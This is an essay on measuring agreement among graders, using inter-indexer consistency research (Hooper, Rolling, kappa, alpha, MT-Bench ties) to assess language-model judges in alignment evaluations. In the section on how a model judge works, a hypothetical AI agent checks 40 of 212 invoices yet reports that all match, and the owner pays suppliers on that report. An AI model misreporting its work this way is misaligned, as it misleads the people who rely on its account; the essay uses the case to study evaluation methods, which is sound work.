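# Measuring the reliability of language model graders with methods from inter-indexer consistency research

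## What indexers and model judges have in common

An indexer is a person who assigns subject terms to documents so that others can find them. Inter-indexer consistency is the extent to which different indexers, working separately, assign the same terms to the same document. Researchers in library and information science have studied it since the 1950s, and *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975* (Leonard, 1977) reviews the first two decades of that work. Researchers who test AI systems now face a similar problem. They use language models to label transcripts and answers, often thousands at a time, and need to know how far to trust the labels. A model judge is a language model that labels or scores an item. Indexers and model judges are both graders, meaning people or models that assign labels or scores.

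Disagreement between graders ended what may have been the first test of retrieval systems, which Gull (1956), *Seven years of work on the organization of materials*, reported. The test compared how two rival American organisations indexed technical reports. The Armed Services Technical Information Agency used conventional subject headings, and Documentation Inc. used "uniterms", single words that a searcher combines when searching. According to Saracevic (2008), *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, each team indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched for answers to the same 98 requests, and judged which of the retrieved documents were relevant. One team counted 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but most were different documents. The first team had accepted 1,640 that the second had not, and the second 980 that the first had not.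 The teams then went through each other's lists and each conceded some documents, but agreement was still 30.9 percent.

That figure is less precise than its decimal point suggests, because the counts behind it are inconsistent. Subtracting 1,640 from 2,200 gives 560 documents in common, but subtracting 980 from 1,998 gives 1,018. On either count, the two teams began with far more documents in dispute than in common. Some of the gap probably came from searching rather than judging, since a team could also miss a document by never looking under the right heading.

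According to Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, the teams disagreed because they interpreted the requests differently and one of them took a more liberal view of what counted as relevant. Sanderson dates the American work to 1953, the same year as a small British test, so whether it came first is open to argument. The British librarian Cyril Cleverdon helped with the British test and later ran the most influential retrieval experiments of the period, at Cranfield in England. In *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, Cleverdon (1991) recalled the American episode as a "debacle" in which the two groups were still arguing about the meaning of the first search question at the end of a second day of meetings.

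Cleverdon's first large experiment avoided the argument by basing each search question on one document in the collection and counting a search as successful if it found that document, so nobody had to decide what was relevant. Later experimenters mostly went back to relevance judgments, but they took a lesson from the fiasco that Saracevic words as "Never, ever use more than a single judge". Following that rule keeps a test running by removing anyone who could disagree with the judge. An evaluation that relies on one model judge avoids conflicting labels in the same way.

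### How an indexer works

Before Gull's teams disagreed about relevance, they had already done a harder labelling job, indexing the documents. *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification* (Golub, Soergel and colleagues, 2016) describes indexing using the international standard ISO 5963. An indexer determines what the document is about, decides which aspects of that content to represent, and translates those aspects into a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of permitted index terms. The Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) vocabulary, for example, has tens of thousands of entries. A document typically receives between 3 and 20 terms.

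Two competent people can disagree at each of these steps. Suppose a medical paper reports a trial in which village clinics gave older patients new glasses and counted their falls over the following year. Without misreading the text, one indexer could decide that the paper is about preventing falls, and another that it is about eye care, with falls as the outcome measure. Golub and colleagues point out that documents do not always state their subject explicitly, and that working it out may require knowledge that the author and the intended reader share but the indexer lacks.

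Even if the two agree on the subject, they still have to decide whether the village setting and the short table of costs each deserve a term. That depends on exhaustivity, meaning how many of a document's topics the index covers, from only the main one to every minor one. Policy on this varies between collections, and a term that is correct under high exhaustivity can be an error under low exhaustivity. Two organisations that index the same paper differently may therefore both be following their own rules.

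The indexers can also differ when they translate a concept into the vocabulary. Both indexers want to record that the patients were old. One picks the heading for aged people in general, and the other picks the narrower heading for people over eighty, because most of the patients were. Their terms differ in specificity, or how narrow they are. Whether this counts as a disagreement depends on whether a researcher compares the concepts the indexers had in mind or the terms they wrote down. This pair would look much more consistent if the researcher compared concepts.

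In request-oriented indexing, the indexer anticipates the topics and uses for which people will want a document and assigns terms to match. This may well serve searchers better, but it adds another source of disagreement, because two indexers can agree entirely about the document and still differ in their guesses about its readers.

These gaps remain even when indexers share a vocabulary. *Indexing consistency* (Reich and Biever, 1991) compared the terms that two indexing organisations had assigned to the same documents from the same thesaurus, a structured controlled vocabulary. The terms matched 24 percent of the time in one sample and 45 percent in the other. The causes it lists include differences in indexing depth, choice of concepts and policy, as well as a vocabulary so specific that it offered many terms with similar meanings. Most of these causes belong to the later steps of the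 standard, so the indexers could have understood every document identically and still produced much of this disagreement.

The usual reference for indexer consistency across the field is Karen Markey's 1984 review of 57 studies. Golub and colleagues report that Markey found levels from 4 percent to 84 percent, with only 18 studies above 50 percent. The studies differed in vocabulary, policy and the people they tested. They also used different measures, which can change the result considerably: Saracevic cites a 1969 study whose indexers were 24 percent consistent by one measure and 41 percent by another. Consistency is therefore a property of a particular labelling job under particular rules, and Markey's range is not an estimate of how well indexers agree in general. A figure from one job cannot stand in for a figure from another, so a figure from librarians is no basis for excusing or condemning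 a model judge.

### How a model judge works

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it deceives its users or evades human control. The developers put the system through many scenarios and save a transcript of each. Few teams can afford to have people read them all, so a second language model, the judge, reads each transcript and labels it according to written instructions, usually called a rubric. The published result is often a single rate, such as the percentage of transcripts the judge labeled deceptive.

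Suppose a small firm asks an AI agent to check its 212 invoices for March against the bank statement. The agent checks 40, which all match, and then the bank's website returns an error. The agent notes in its working log that the rest are probably fine, but tells the firm that the March invoices match the statement. The owner then pays the suppliers.

To decide whether the agent deceived anyone, a model judge has to work through much the same steps as the indexer with the paper about glasses. It must establish what happened, and the decisive detail (40 out of 212) may be in the middle of a long log, where one judge notices it and another misses it. It must decide which aspects matter: the false report, the omission of the website error, or the signs in the log that the agent had some idea it was guessing. Finally, it must translate its findings into the terms of the rubric. If the rubric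 defines deception as making a false statement, the label is easy to choose. If the rubric requires an intent to mislead, a careful judge might reasonably call the agent's behavior carelessness or overclaiming, but a rubric that offers only "deceptive" and "not deceptive" has no label for either.

The format of the question affects how judges can disagree. With a yes/no criterion, such as "the agent told the user something it had reason to doubt", two judges can differ only by giving opposite answers, and the label does not record how close either judge was to the threshold. A numeric score keeps that information. Asked to rate the dishonesty of the invoice agent from 1 to 10, one judge might answer 4 and another 7. Yet the two might rank a hundred transcripts in exactly the same order, with one judge consistently harsher. If the developers then count every score of 5 or more as deceptive,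 this difference in harshness becomes a difference in verdicts. Gull's teams disagreed in the same way, because one was more liberal than the other.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two transcripts, or two answers to the same question, and picks the one that is better by some standard. This avoids that problem because a harsh judge and a lenient one can agree on every pair. However, the result is only relative. If the invoice agent is compared with an agent that checked no invoices and reported success, it will probably win on honesty, but that doesn't show whether it was honest. Pairwise comparison is therefore a good way to decide which of two models to prefer, but a poor way to find out how often a model deceives people.

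### Where the comparison holds

The two jobs are alike in fairly basic ways. In both, a grader has to interpret an item to label it, following a policy that somebody else wrote, for users who will mostly see only the label. In both, it is also hard to say what would settle a dispute. Researchers usually score graders against a gold standard, the labels they treat as correct, but in retrieval testing those labels were themselves human judgments. A gold standard for the invoice agent would also require someone to read the transcript and decide.

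The most obvious difference is that an indexer picks a few terms from thousands, while a model judge usually picks one label from a few. Golub and colleagues report that indexers become less likely to choose the same terms as the vocabulary grows, so model judges should agree more often for that reason alone. Chance also raises agreement much more between judges than between indexers. Two indexers who each chose ten terms at random from MeSH would almost never choose the same one, whereas two judges who each called 95 percent of transcripts harmless at random would agree on about 90 percent of them. An agreement of 40 percent between indexers may therefore reflect more shared understanding than an agreement of 90 percent between judges.

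Gull's relevance dispute is a closer precedent for the model judge than indexing is, since a relevance judgment is usually a plain yes or no. People in that dispute still disagreed, even with only two labels. Saracevic, summarising later studies with many caveats, puts the overlap between different groups of relevance judges at around 30 percent in general, rising to 80 percent or more with expert judges in laboratory conditions. But this overlap excludes the documents that everyone rejected. Evaluators often count every matching label as agreement, and the same judges would look far more consistent by that measure.

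Index terms and judge labels are also used differently. If a document is missing an index term, somebody's search fails to find it. Evaluators often combine a judge's labels into a rate, where a wrongly flagged transcript can cancel out a wrongly cleared one, so the rate can be about right even when many of the labels are wrong. The errors don't cancel if they are all in the same direction. Cancelling also doesn't help when developers use the judge to pick out transcripts for a person to read, because this is a form of retrieval, and each missed transcript matters as a missed document does in a library search.

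Inter-indexer consistency measures agreement between two people, who differ in training and circumstances. Running one model judge twice on the same transcript measures intra-grader consistency, which is how far a single grader repeats its own labels. High intra-grader consistency doesn't show that a different grader would agree.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how reproducible labels are across graders or occasions, while validity is whether the labels capture what they are meant to capture. A judge that flags every false sentence as deception might be extremely reliable, returning the same label on every run and matching every other judge that applies the same rule. Its labels would still be invalid as a measure of deception, because they would lump honest mistakes together with lies. Agreement figures measure reliability, and using them as evidence of validity requires a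 further argument. Information scientists have long known that consistent indexing can still be wrong.

Poor reliability, by contrast, does seem to limit validity, because if two judges give the invoice transcript opposite labels, at least one of them must be wrong. Golub and colleagues likewise call high consistency a necessary but not sufficient condition for correct indexing. However, this reasoning assumes that each item has exactly one correct label, which is not obvious for a paper about glasses and falls.

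There are three views of how to interpret agreement between graders. The first is that agreement is evidence of quality, because graders who work separately and choose the same label are probably responding to something in the item. The second is that graders can agree and be wrong, because they may share a habit or blind spot that leads them to the same mistake. The third is that some disagreement is not error, because an item can support more than one defensible label.

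## How agreement is measured

Most studies of indexers express consistency with one of two formulas, which Hooper proposed in 1965 and Rolling in 1981. Each compares the terms that two indexers gave the same document. Hooper's measure is the number of terms they share, divided by the number of distinct terms on the two lists together. Rolling's is twice the number of shared terms, divided by the sum of the lengths of the two lists. Medelyan (2009), in *Human-competitive automatic topic indexing*, sets out both. If the first indexer assigns A terms, the second assigns B, and C terms appear on both lists, then:

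Hooper: H = C / (A + B − C)

Rolling: R = 2C / (A + B)

Hooper's formula subtracts C because A + B counts every shared term twice. Suppose one indexer gives a paper five terms, another gives it eight, and four of them match. The lists contain nine distinct terms, so Hooper's measure gives 4/9, or 44 percent. Rolling's gives 8/13, or 62 percent. A reader who saw these figures in two different studies would probably think one team of indexers was much better than the other.

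Statisticians know Hooper's measure as the Jaccard coefficient and Rolling's as the Dice coefficient. Rolling's formula is also the F1 score, or F-measure, that computer scientists use to test search engines and automatic labelling. Medelyan attributes the duplicate names to a lack of contact between people who study human indexing and people who build automatic indexers.

Converting one measure into the other takes a little algebra. Dividing the top and bottom of Hooper's formula by A + B gives H = [C/(A + B)] / [1 − C/(A + B)]. Since C/(A + B) is half of R, this simplifies to H = R / (2 − R), and solving for R gives:

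R = 2H / (1 + H)

Hooper's and Rolling's measures give the same value when the lists are identical or have nothing in common. Otherwise Rolling's is higher, and the gap peaks at 17 percentage points when Hooper's is 41 percent. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, put the results of studies since the 1960s at roughly 10 to 60 percent, so a typical study falls where the choice of formula matters most. They report that Hooper's is the more common choice. Medelyan thinks the choice depends mostly on the researcher's personal preference.

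In *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO*, Leininger (2000) applied both measures to 60 records that the producers of PsycINFO, a database of psychology literature, had accidentally processed twice between 1996 and 1998. These duplicates are good evidence because the indexers had no reason to think anyone would compare their work. Consistency, averaged over five aspects of the indexing, was 50.4 percent by Hooper's measure and 60.83 percent by Rolling's.

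The size of the gap varied between the five aspects. The figures were 49.02 and 63.32 percent for the indexing as a whole, but 44.17 and 45.00 percent for classification codes, probably because most records had only one classification code. Two lists of one term each match either completely or not at all, and both formulas give the same score in either case. Leininger's figures also show that the conversion is only approximate for averages. A Hooper score of 49.02 percent converts to 65.8 percent, not 63.32, because converting the average score gives a higher result than converting each record's score and then averaging.

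Both measures also depend on how long the lists are. In the example of five and eight terms, if all five of the first indexer's terms had matched, Hooper's measure would still have been only 62.5 percent and Rolling's about 77 percent. A difference in exhaustivity therefore counts as inconsistency, even if the indexers never chose conflicting terms. An asymmetric measure makes the cause easier to see because it gives each indexer a separate figure. In the example, the second indexer used 80 percent of the first one's terms, but the first used only 50 percent of the second one's. When one list comes from an algorithm and the other is the gold standard, these two figures are precision and recall, and Rolling's measure is their harmonic mean.

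### More than two graders

With three or more indexers, researchers usually calculate consistency for each pair and take the average. Iivonen (1993), in *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish review of these formulas, shows that one outlier can halve that average. Four indexers assigned terms to a book about industrial disputes at a Finnish company's mills. The three pairs among the first three indexers scored 33.3, 0 and 60 percent on Hooper's measure, an average of 31.1. The fourth indexer shared no terms with the others, which added three more zeros and lowered the average to 15.6 percent.

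Rolling also proposed a group formula that counts only the terms chosen by every indexer. It gives zero for this book. Iivonen objects that it would also give zero if nine out of ten indexers assigned identical lists and the tenth chose entirely different terms, the same score as when no two indexers share a term. Rolling's weighted version gives some credit for terms that only part of the group shares, but one outlier can still lower the score considerably. A panel of four model judges has the same problem, since each judge belongs to three of the six pairs. Publishing the figure for each pair takes six numbers instead of one, but shows whether the panel disagrees in general or has a single outlier.

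### Credit for important terms and near misses

Hooper's and Rolling's measures treat all terms alike, so agreeing on a paper's main subject counts the same as agreeing on a minor detail. Zunde and Dexter (1969), in *Indexing consistency and quality*, developed a measure that gives more weight to agreement on important terms. They based it on fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. Medelyan explains that a term's importance depends on how many indexers choose it, so if four indexers all choose term X and only one of them chooses term Y, X is four times as significant as Y.

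A simple formula in this spirit replaces the counts in Hooper's measure with weights, where w is the share of a panel of indexers who chose the term:

weighted consistency = (sum of w over the shared terms) / (sum of w over all distinct terms)

The lists of five and eight terms in the earlier example have four terms in common and five that appear on only one list. If 90 percent of a large panel chose each shared term and 20 percent chose each of the others, weighted consistency is 3.6/4.6, or 78 percent. If the percentages were reversed, so that the two indexers agreed only on details, weighted consistency would be 0.8/5.3, or 15 percent. Hooper's measure gives 44 percent in both cases.

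The weights have to come from a group larger than the two indexers being compared. With only those two, every shared term has a weight of 1 and every unshared term a weight of 1/2, and the formula becomes Rolling's measure. Medelyan doubts that fuzzy sets are needed even with a larger group, because an indexer who chooses popular terms already scores well when compared with many colleagues. That is true of an indexer's average, but it doesn't help interpret the score of a single pair. A more basic worry is that this kind of weighting treats popularity as importance. If only one indexer in ten recognizes a paper's main subject, the measure gives the term for that subject little weight.

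Near misses are a separate problem. Iivonen's fourth indexer had used the Finnish term for labour disputes where two colleagues had used the term for industrial action, and the formula gave no credit for it. Medelyan and Witten, in *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus*, dealt with this in 2006 by representing each indexer's terms as a vector, with one position for each term in the vocabulary. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If every position is 1 or 0, according to whether the indexer used the term, this is:

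cosine = C / √(A × B)

For the lists of five and eight terms, this measure gives 4/√40, or 63 percent, close to Rolling's figure. It also gives partial credit for related terms. If an indexer did not use a term but used a related one, the unused term's position gets a value between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the thesaurus links the two. For example, if one of the unmatched terms on the first list is "aged", one on the second is "aged, 80 and over", and the link is worth 0.5, the numerator rises from 4 to 5, the denominator becomes √(5.25 × 8.25), and consistency rises to 76 percent.

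Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva got a similar effect by hand. They gave half a point when one indexer's term was a narrower version of the other's, and a full point for very similar concepts. In their example, one indexer uses three terms and another uses four. One term matches exactly, and one list has "biomedical journals" where the other has "scientific journals". The half point raises Hooper's measure from 17 percent to 27 percent (1.5/5.5).

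Whether near misses should get partial credit depends on how the labels will be used. Medelyan argues that conceptual consistency reflects how far indexers agree about a document, but that search systems rarely match concepts, so someone who searches for one term will miss documents indexed under a related one. Similarly, if one model judge labels a transcript "deceptive" and another labels it "overclaiming", both labels probably describe the same behaviour, and partial credit would reflect that. But if the developers publish only the rate of deception, the choice between the two labels affects the published figure, because only "deceptive" counts toward it.

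### Correcting for chance

None of these measures takes account of agreement by luck, which is far more common with two labels than with thousands of index terms. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the share of items on which two graders chose the same label. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would agree based on their label frequencies alone. To find it, one multiplies the shares of items that the two graders gave each label, then adds the products. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as their label frequencies predict, and negative when they agree less often.

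Suppose two graders look through 200 transcripts for deception.

| | Second grader flags | Second grader does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First grader does not flag | 5 | 185 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The two graders agree on 190 of the 200 transcripts, so raw agreement is 95 percent. Each grader flags ten transcripts, or 5 percent, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905. Kappa is therefore 0.045/0.095, or 0.47. The indexing measures also apply if each grader's flagged transcripts are treated as a list of index terms. The two lists share five entries, so Rolling's measure is 10/20, or 50 percent, and Hooper's is 5/15, or 33 percent.

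All four figures are correct. The graders agree on 95 percent of all transcripts, but on only a third of those that at least one of them judged deceptive. The 50 percent figure is the one to use for estimating how often a second grader would confirm a flag, because half of each grader's flags were confirmed by the other.

Kappa comes out close to Rolling's measure in this example, and that isn't a coincidence. Let a be the number of items that both graders flag, b and c the numbers that only one of them flags, and d the number that neither flags. For two labels, the formula for kappa then becomes:

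κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

As d grows and the other counts stay the same, the terms without d become negligible and the rest simplify to 2a/(2a + b + c), which is Rolling's measure. Medelyan credits this result to a 2005 paper by Hripcsak and Rothschild, and *F-measure* (2025) demonstrates it in code. The next table keeps the flags from the example and changes only the number of transcripts that neither grader flagged.

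| Flagged by neither | Total transcripts | Raw agreement | Kappa | Rolling | Hooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 50% | 0.00 | 50% | 33% |
| 35 | 50 | 80% | 0.38 | 50% | 33% |
| 185 | 200 | 95% | 0.47 | 50% | 33% |
| 1,985 | 2,000 | 99.5% | 0.50 | 50% | 33% |

A developer can raise raw agreement to almost any level by adding harmless transcripts to the test. Kappa rises too, but it can't go above 0.50 unless the graders agree on more of the flags.

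Indexing with a large vocabulary is an extreme version of the bottom row. For every document, an indexer in effect answers yes or no for each heading in the vocabulary, and nearly all the answers are no. With 30,000 headings, the lists of five and eight terms give a kappa of 0.6153, against 0.6154 by Rolling's measure, because there is practically no chance agreement to remove. Chance agreement is higher for headings that apply to a large share of documents. Leininger found the highest consistency, 66.24 percent by Hooper's measure, for check tags, which are routine labels for things such as the population studied. Some of that agreement may well be chance.

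The agreement expected by chance can be high even when a grader has many labels to choose from. *Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers Via the Internet* used raw agreement instead of kappa, on the grounds that expected agreement is close to zero when there are many categories. This is true if the labels are spread fairly evenly. But if two judges each mark 95 percent of transcripts "none", their expected agreement is about 90 percent, even if the rubric lists 30 kinds of misconduct.

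### What kappa is sensitive to

Kappa depends on prevalence, the share of items that truly have the property. Suppose the two graders again disagree about ten transcripts out of 200, five in each direction, but now both flag 95 and both clear the other 95. Raw agreement is still 95 percent, but kappa is 0.90. Di Eugenio and Glass, in *The Kappa Statistic*, warned that researchers who label text had largely neglected this effect.

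Kappa depends on how common deception is among the transcripts, so the same number of disagreements can produce very different scores. There is a good reason for this, although some people consider it a defect. When only ten or fifteen transcripts might be deceptive, ten disagreements leave very little evidence that the graders can recognise deception at all. However, a kappa from a test full of deception is not comparable with one from ordinary use, where deception is rare.

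Norman, Rivera and Hughes describe a case where the effect made kappa useless in *Reliability without Validity* (2026). RewardBench is a standard test made of pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. The usual software always puts the better answer in position A, so the correct label is always "A". Observed and expected agreement are then the same number (the share of pairs for which the judge picks A), and kappa is zero for every judge, even one that is right 95 percent of the time. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898 on the same test.

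The other influence Di Eugenio and Glass discuss is bias, meaning a difference in how often the graders use each label. Suppose that in the first example one grader had flagged 15 transcripts and the other only five, all among those 15. Raw agreement would still be 95 percent and Rolling's measure 50 percent, while kappa would rise from 0.47 to 0.48. One grader would be reporting three times as much deception as the other, but none of these measures would show it. The simplest remedy is to publish how many items each grader flagged.

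Krippendorff's alpha handles cases that Cohen's kappa does not, including more than two graders and labels that are numbers or ranks. It works with disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels that graders gave to the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole set, regardless of item. For unordered categories, two labels disagree by 1 if they differ and by 0 if they match. For scores, the disagreement is usually the squared difference, so a 4 and a 5 disagree by 1, while a 4 and a 9 disagree by 25.

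With two graders and plain categories, alpha and kappa are nearly equal. In the example of 200 transcripts, alpha is 0.475 and kappa is 0.474. Norman and colleagues treat them as identical in this situation, but in their results alpha is up to 0.02 lower than kappa on one benchmark. Alpha is lower when the graders use the labels at different rates, because kappa uses each grader's label frequencies separately while alpha pools them.

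### Ties and the MT-Bench figures

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people matched each other. This is the best-known agreement figure for model judges. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six language models to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose the better of two answers or call a tie, and gave GPT-4 the same choice.

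That conclusion leaves out ties. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with humans on 85 percent of votes when neither side had called a tie, and humans agreed with each other on 81 percent. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent. Leaving out ties removed 484 of the 1,343 votes that compared GPT-4 with a person, more than a third. GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed with the order, so some of its ties did not mean that it judged the answers equal.

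Random choice would produce 50 percent agreement without ties and about 33 percent with them, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Using those baselines, kappa for GPT-4's agreement with humans is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them, and kappa for agreement among the humans is 0.62 and 0.45.

In a much larger 2026 study, Norman and colleagues tested 21 model judges from nine companies on three benchmarks, including MT-Bench, and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with human labels ranged from 79 to 85 percent, while kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511. They call this gap, which averaged 38.6 percentage points, "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. In their summary, a judge with 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

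Correcting for chance can't explain the gap between 85 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.48. Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as a balanced mix of A, B and tie, with expected agreement of about one third. In that case, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or 0.775. A kappa of 0.48 would require expected agreement of 71 percent, and both graders would have to use one label for more than four-fifths of the items.

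The mismatch arises because the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues state that their raw figure excludes every item that humans labelled a tie. They do not say outright whether kappa does too, but it almost certainly includes the ties, because they compare each judge with the full set of human labels and an expected agreement of one third makes sense only for three labels.

Correcting for chance accounts for roughly half of the drop from 85 percent agreement without ties to a kappa of 0.48. With an expected agreement of one third, that kappa implies raw agreement of about 65 percent with ties included, close to the 66 percent that Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-4. Including ties therefore lowers the figure by about 20 points, and correcting for chance lowers it by about 17 more. The split depends somewhat on the assumed tie rates. If humans called a tie on a fifth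 of the items and the judge on a tenth, for example, chance correction would account for 20 points and ties for 17.

The treatment of ties also affects which judge looks better. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 had slightly higher raw agreement than Llama 3.3 70B (84.3 versus 84.1 percent) but a lower kappa (0.440 versus 0.465). Chance correction alone would hardly separate two judges with such similar raw scores, so the difference probably comes from the tied items, which are included only in kappa.

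On the other two benchmarks the gap was smaller, averaging about 24 points on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, and about 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the pattern to MT-Bench's balanced labels, which they believe raise expected agreement, but balanced labels lower it. Three equally common labels give an expected agreement of 33 percent, two give 50 percent, and uneven labels give more. With two balanced labels, kappa should be twice the raw agreement, minus one. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94.3 percent of the RewardBench labels, so its kappa should have been 0.886, and it was 0.879. The correction for chance therefore explains nearly all of the gap on RewardBench, and the gap is small mainly because the judges made few mistakes.

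Norman and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.48 as moderate, which is much weaker agreement than "85 percent" suggests. But the people in the 2023 study reached only about 0.45 with each other when ties counted, so a judge at 0.48 agrees with a person about as well as another person does. The task itself seems to limit agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.489 on MT-Bench but 0.875 on JudgeBench, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place among the 21 judges on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. The kappas on MT-Bench fell within a narrow range and showed little of this difference between the two judges.

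Leaving out ties can hide large differences between judges as well. Zheng and colleagues also compared three model judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two anonymous answers. Without ties, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with the users on 87, 83 and 84 percent of votes. With ties, the figures were 64, 54 and 53 percent. GPT-3.5 and Claude gave fewer clear verdicts than GPT-4, so dropping the ties removed many of the cases they had failed to decide.

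Leaving ties out can still make sense. A tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, or that the grader had no preference, and a developer who only wants to know which model wins may not need any of this information. But a figure that excludes ties describes the easier items, and readers tend to apply it to the whole test.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) kept ties and reported kappa, which was 0.08 between crowd workers and experts, 0.09 between GPT-4 and the experts, and 0.51 between GPT-4 and the early Claude model. These results look very different from the "over 80 percent" agreement on MT-Bench, but the choice of measure explains only part of the contrast. The graders also had a different task, because GPT-4 had written all the answers, with errors planted on purpose, and the people called ties more often than the models did.

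### Which measure suits which format

No single measure works for every kind of judging.

| What the grader does | Suitable measure | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns several terms from a large vocabulary | Hooper's or Rolling's, by name | Average number of terms per indexer |
| Flags a few items among many | Rolling's on the flags, and kappa | All four counts |
| Picks one of several labels | Kappa, or alpha for more than two graders | How often each grader used each label |
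| Gives a score | Alpha with squared differences | Each grader's average score |
| Picks the better of two answers | Kappa with ties included | Agreement without ties, and the share of items dropped |
| Marks passages in a transcript | Rolling's | The rule for when two passages match |

When judges give scores, the choice of measure can determine whether they seem to agree. Suppose one judge rates three transcripts 2, 5 and 8 for dishonesty, and a harsher judge rates them 4, 7 and 10. No scores match, so raw agreement is zero, and so is alpha if it treats the scores as plain categories. If alpha is calculated from the squared differences between scores, it is 0.76. A correlation coefficient would be 1 because it ignores the constant gap of two points. It would therefore miss the difference in harshness, which can change verdicts once the developers set a cutoff.

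Marking passages is the one format in the table where kappa can't be calculated, because there is no fixed number of passages that both judges left unmarked. If two judges highlight where an agent misled its user, for example, one may mark a whole paragraph and the other half a sentence. The documentation of GATE, a toolkit for labelling text, makes this point about marking names in a document. Rolling's measure needs only the passages that at least one judge marked. Its result still depends on how much two passages have to overlap to count as a match, so the same highlights can count as disagreement under a strict rule and agreement under a lenient one.

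## The case for agreement as evidence of quality

Indexing has no answer key, because any list of correct terms is itself the work of an indexer. American cataloguers have therefore treated the Library of Congress's records as the standard, for lack of anything more absolute.

Rolling's 1981 article, *Indexing consistency, quality and efficiency*, distinguishes indexing quality, effectiveness and consistency. Quality is whether the terms accurately represent the document's content. Effectiveness is whether searchers retrieve the document every time it is relevant to their query. Consistency is only whether indexers agree. Database producers cared about quality and effectiveness, but both were cumbersome and expensive to measure, so they measured consistency instead.

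Measuring consistency takes a producer much less work than measuring effectiveness, because it requires only a second indexer. Measuring effectiveness requires real requests and people to judge which documents answer them, and Gull's teams ran into trouble with those judgments. In *Automatic Annotation of Multilingual Text Collections with a Conceptual Thesaurus*, Pouliquen, Steinberger and Ignat report that professional indexers at several European institutions handle fewer than thirty documents a day. At that rate, one person would need about four days to index a hundred documents a second time.

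There is a decent argument, beyond convenience, that consistency between indexers is a good substitute for a direct measure of quality. Suppose two indexers each pick the right main heading for a paper 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both will be right 49 percent of the time. With thousands of headings available, they will hardly ever make the same mistake, so nearly all their matches will be correct. Agreement is therefore roughly p², where p is each indexer's accuracy.

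With only two labels, graders often make the same mistake by coincidence, and the formula becomes:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two equally accurate graders who agree on 90 percent of transcripts would then each be right about 95 percent of the time. The equation has a second solution, in which each is right only about 5 percent of the time, but most people would rule that out. This reasoning holds only if the graders' mistakes are independent and each item has a correct label.

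Rolling assessed each indexing environment separately when judging whether agreement could substitute for quality. The substitution seems safest where indexers share a vocabulary, training and a policy on exhaustivity, because a disagreement is then more likely to be an error.

Cataloguing researchers have also claimed, more directly, that documents indexed more consistently are easier to retrieve. The evidence is an association in earlier consistency studies, many of which left important variables uncontrolled, for example by comparing databases with different indexing policies. The association could also arise without consistency helping searchers, because a paper with one obvious subject is easy both to index consistently and to find. William Cooper argued in 1969 that making indexers more consistent could even make retrieval worse.

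### People as the ceiling for programs

If two human indexers agree on only half of their terms, it makes little sense to expect a program to match either of them completely. Medelyan and Witten consider a program good enough when it agrees with human indexers as well as those indexers agree with each other. Medelyan uses the term "human-competitive" for this in the title of her thesis.

Pouliquen and colleagues used a version of this test. They built a program that assigns terms from EUROVOC, a controlled vocabulary of about 6,000 terms that European Union institutions use, and asked two professional indexers to evaluate its output. One evaluated the terms for 162 English texts, and the other evaluated the terms for 98 Spanish texts. Both also evaluated the terms that human indexers had assigned to the same texts, without knowing which terms came from people.

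The English evaluator accepted 74 percent of the human-assigned terms as good, and the Spanish evaluator accepted 84 percent. Including terms that were slightly too broad or too narrow raised these figures to 78 and 87 percent, which Pouliquen and colleagues took as the most a program could achieve. The evaluators accepted 67 percent of the program's top eight terms in English and 69 percent of its top eleven in Spanish, or about 86 and 80 percent of those maximums.

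That comparison puts the program at a disadvantage, because the human indexers had assigned fewer than six terms per text on average and the program's suggestions got worse further down its list. Its top five terms scored 75 percent in English and 82 percent in Spanish, around 95 percent of the ceiling in both languages.

However, the evaluators behind this ceiling saw each term and decided whether to accept it, which is much easier than independently thinking of the same term, as inter-indexer consistency requires. That is probably why 78 and 87 percent are so far above the usual consistency figures. Because each language had only one evaluator, the ceiling also depends on how generous that person was. The Spanish evaluator accepted an average of 11.6 terms per text as suitable, and the English evaluator accepted 8.15.

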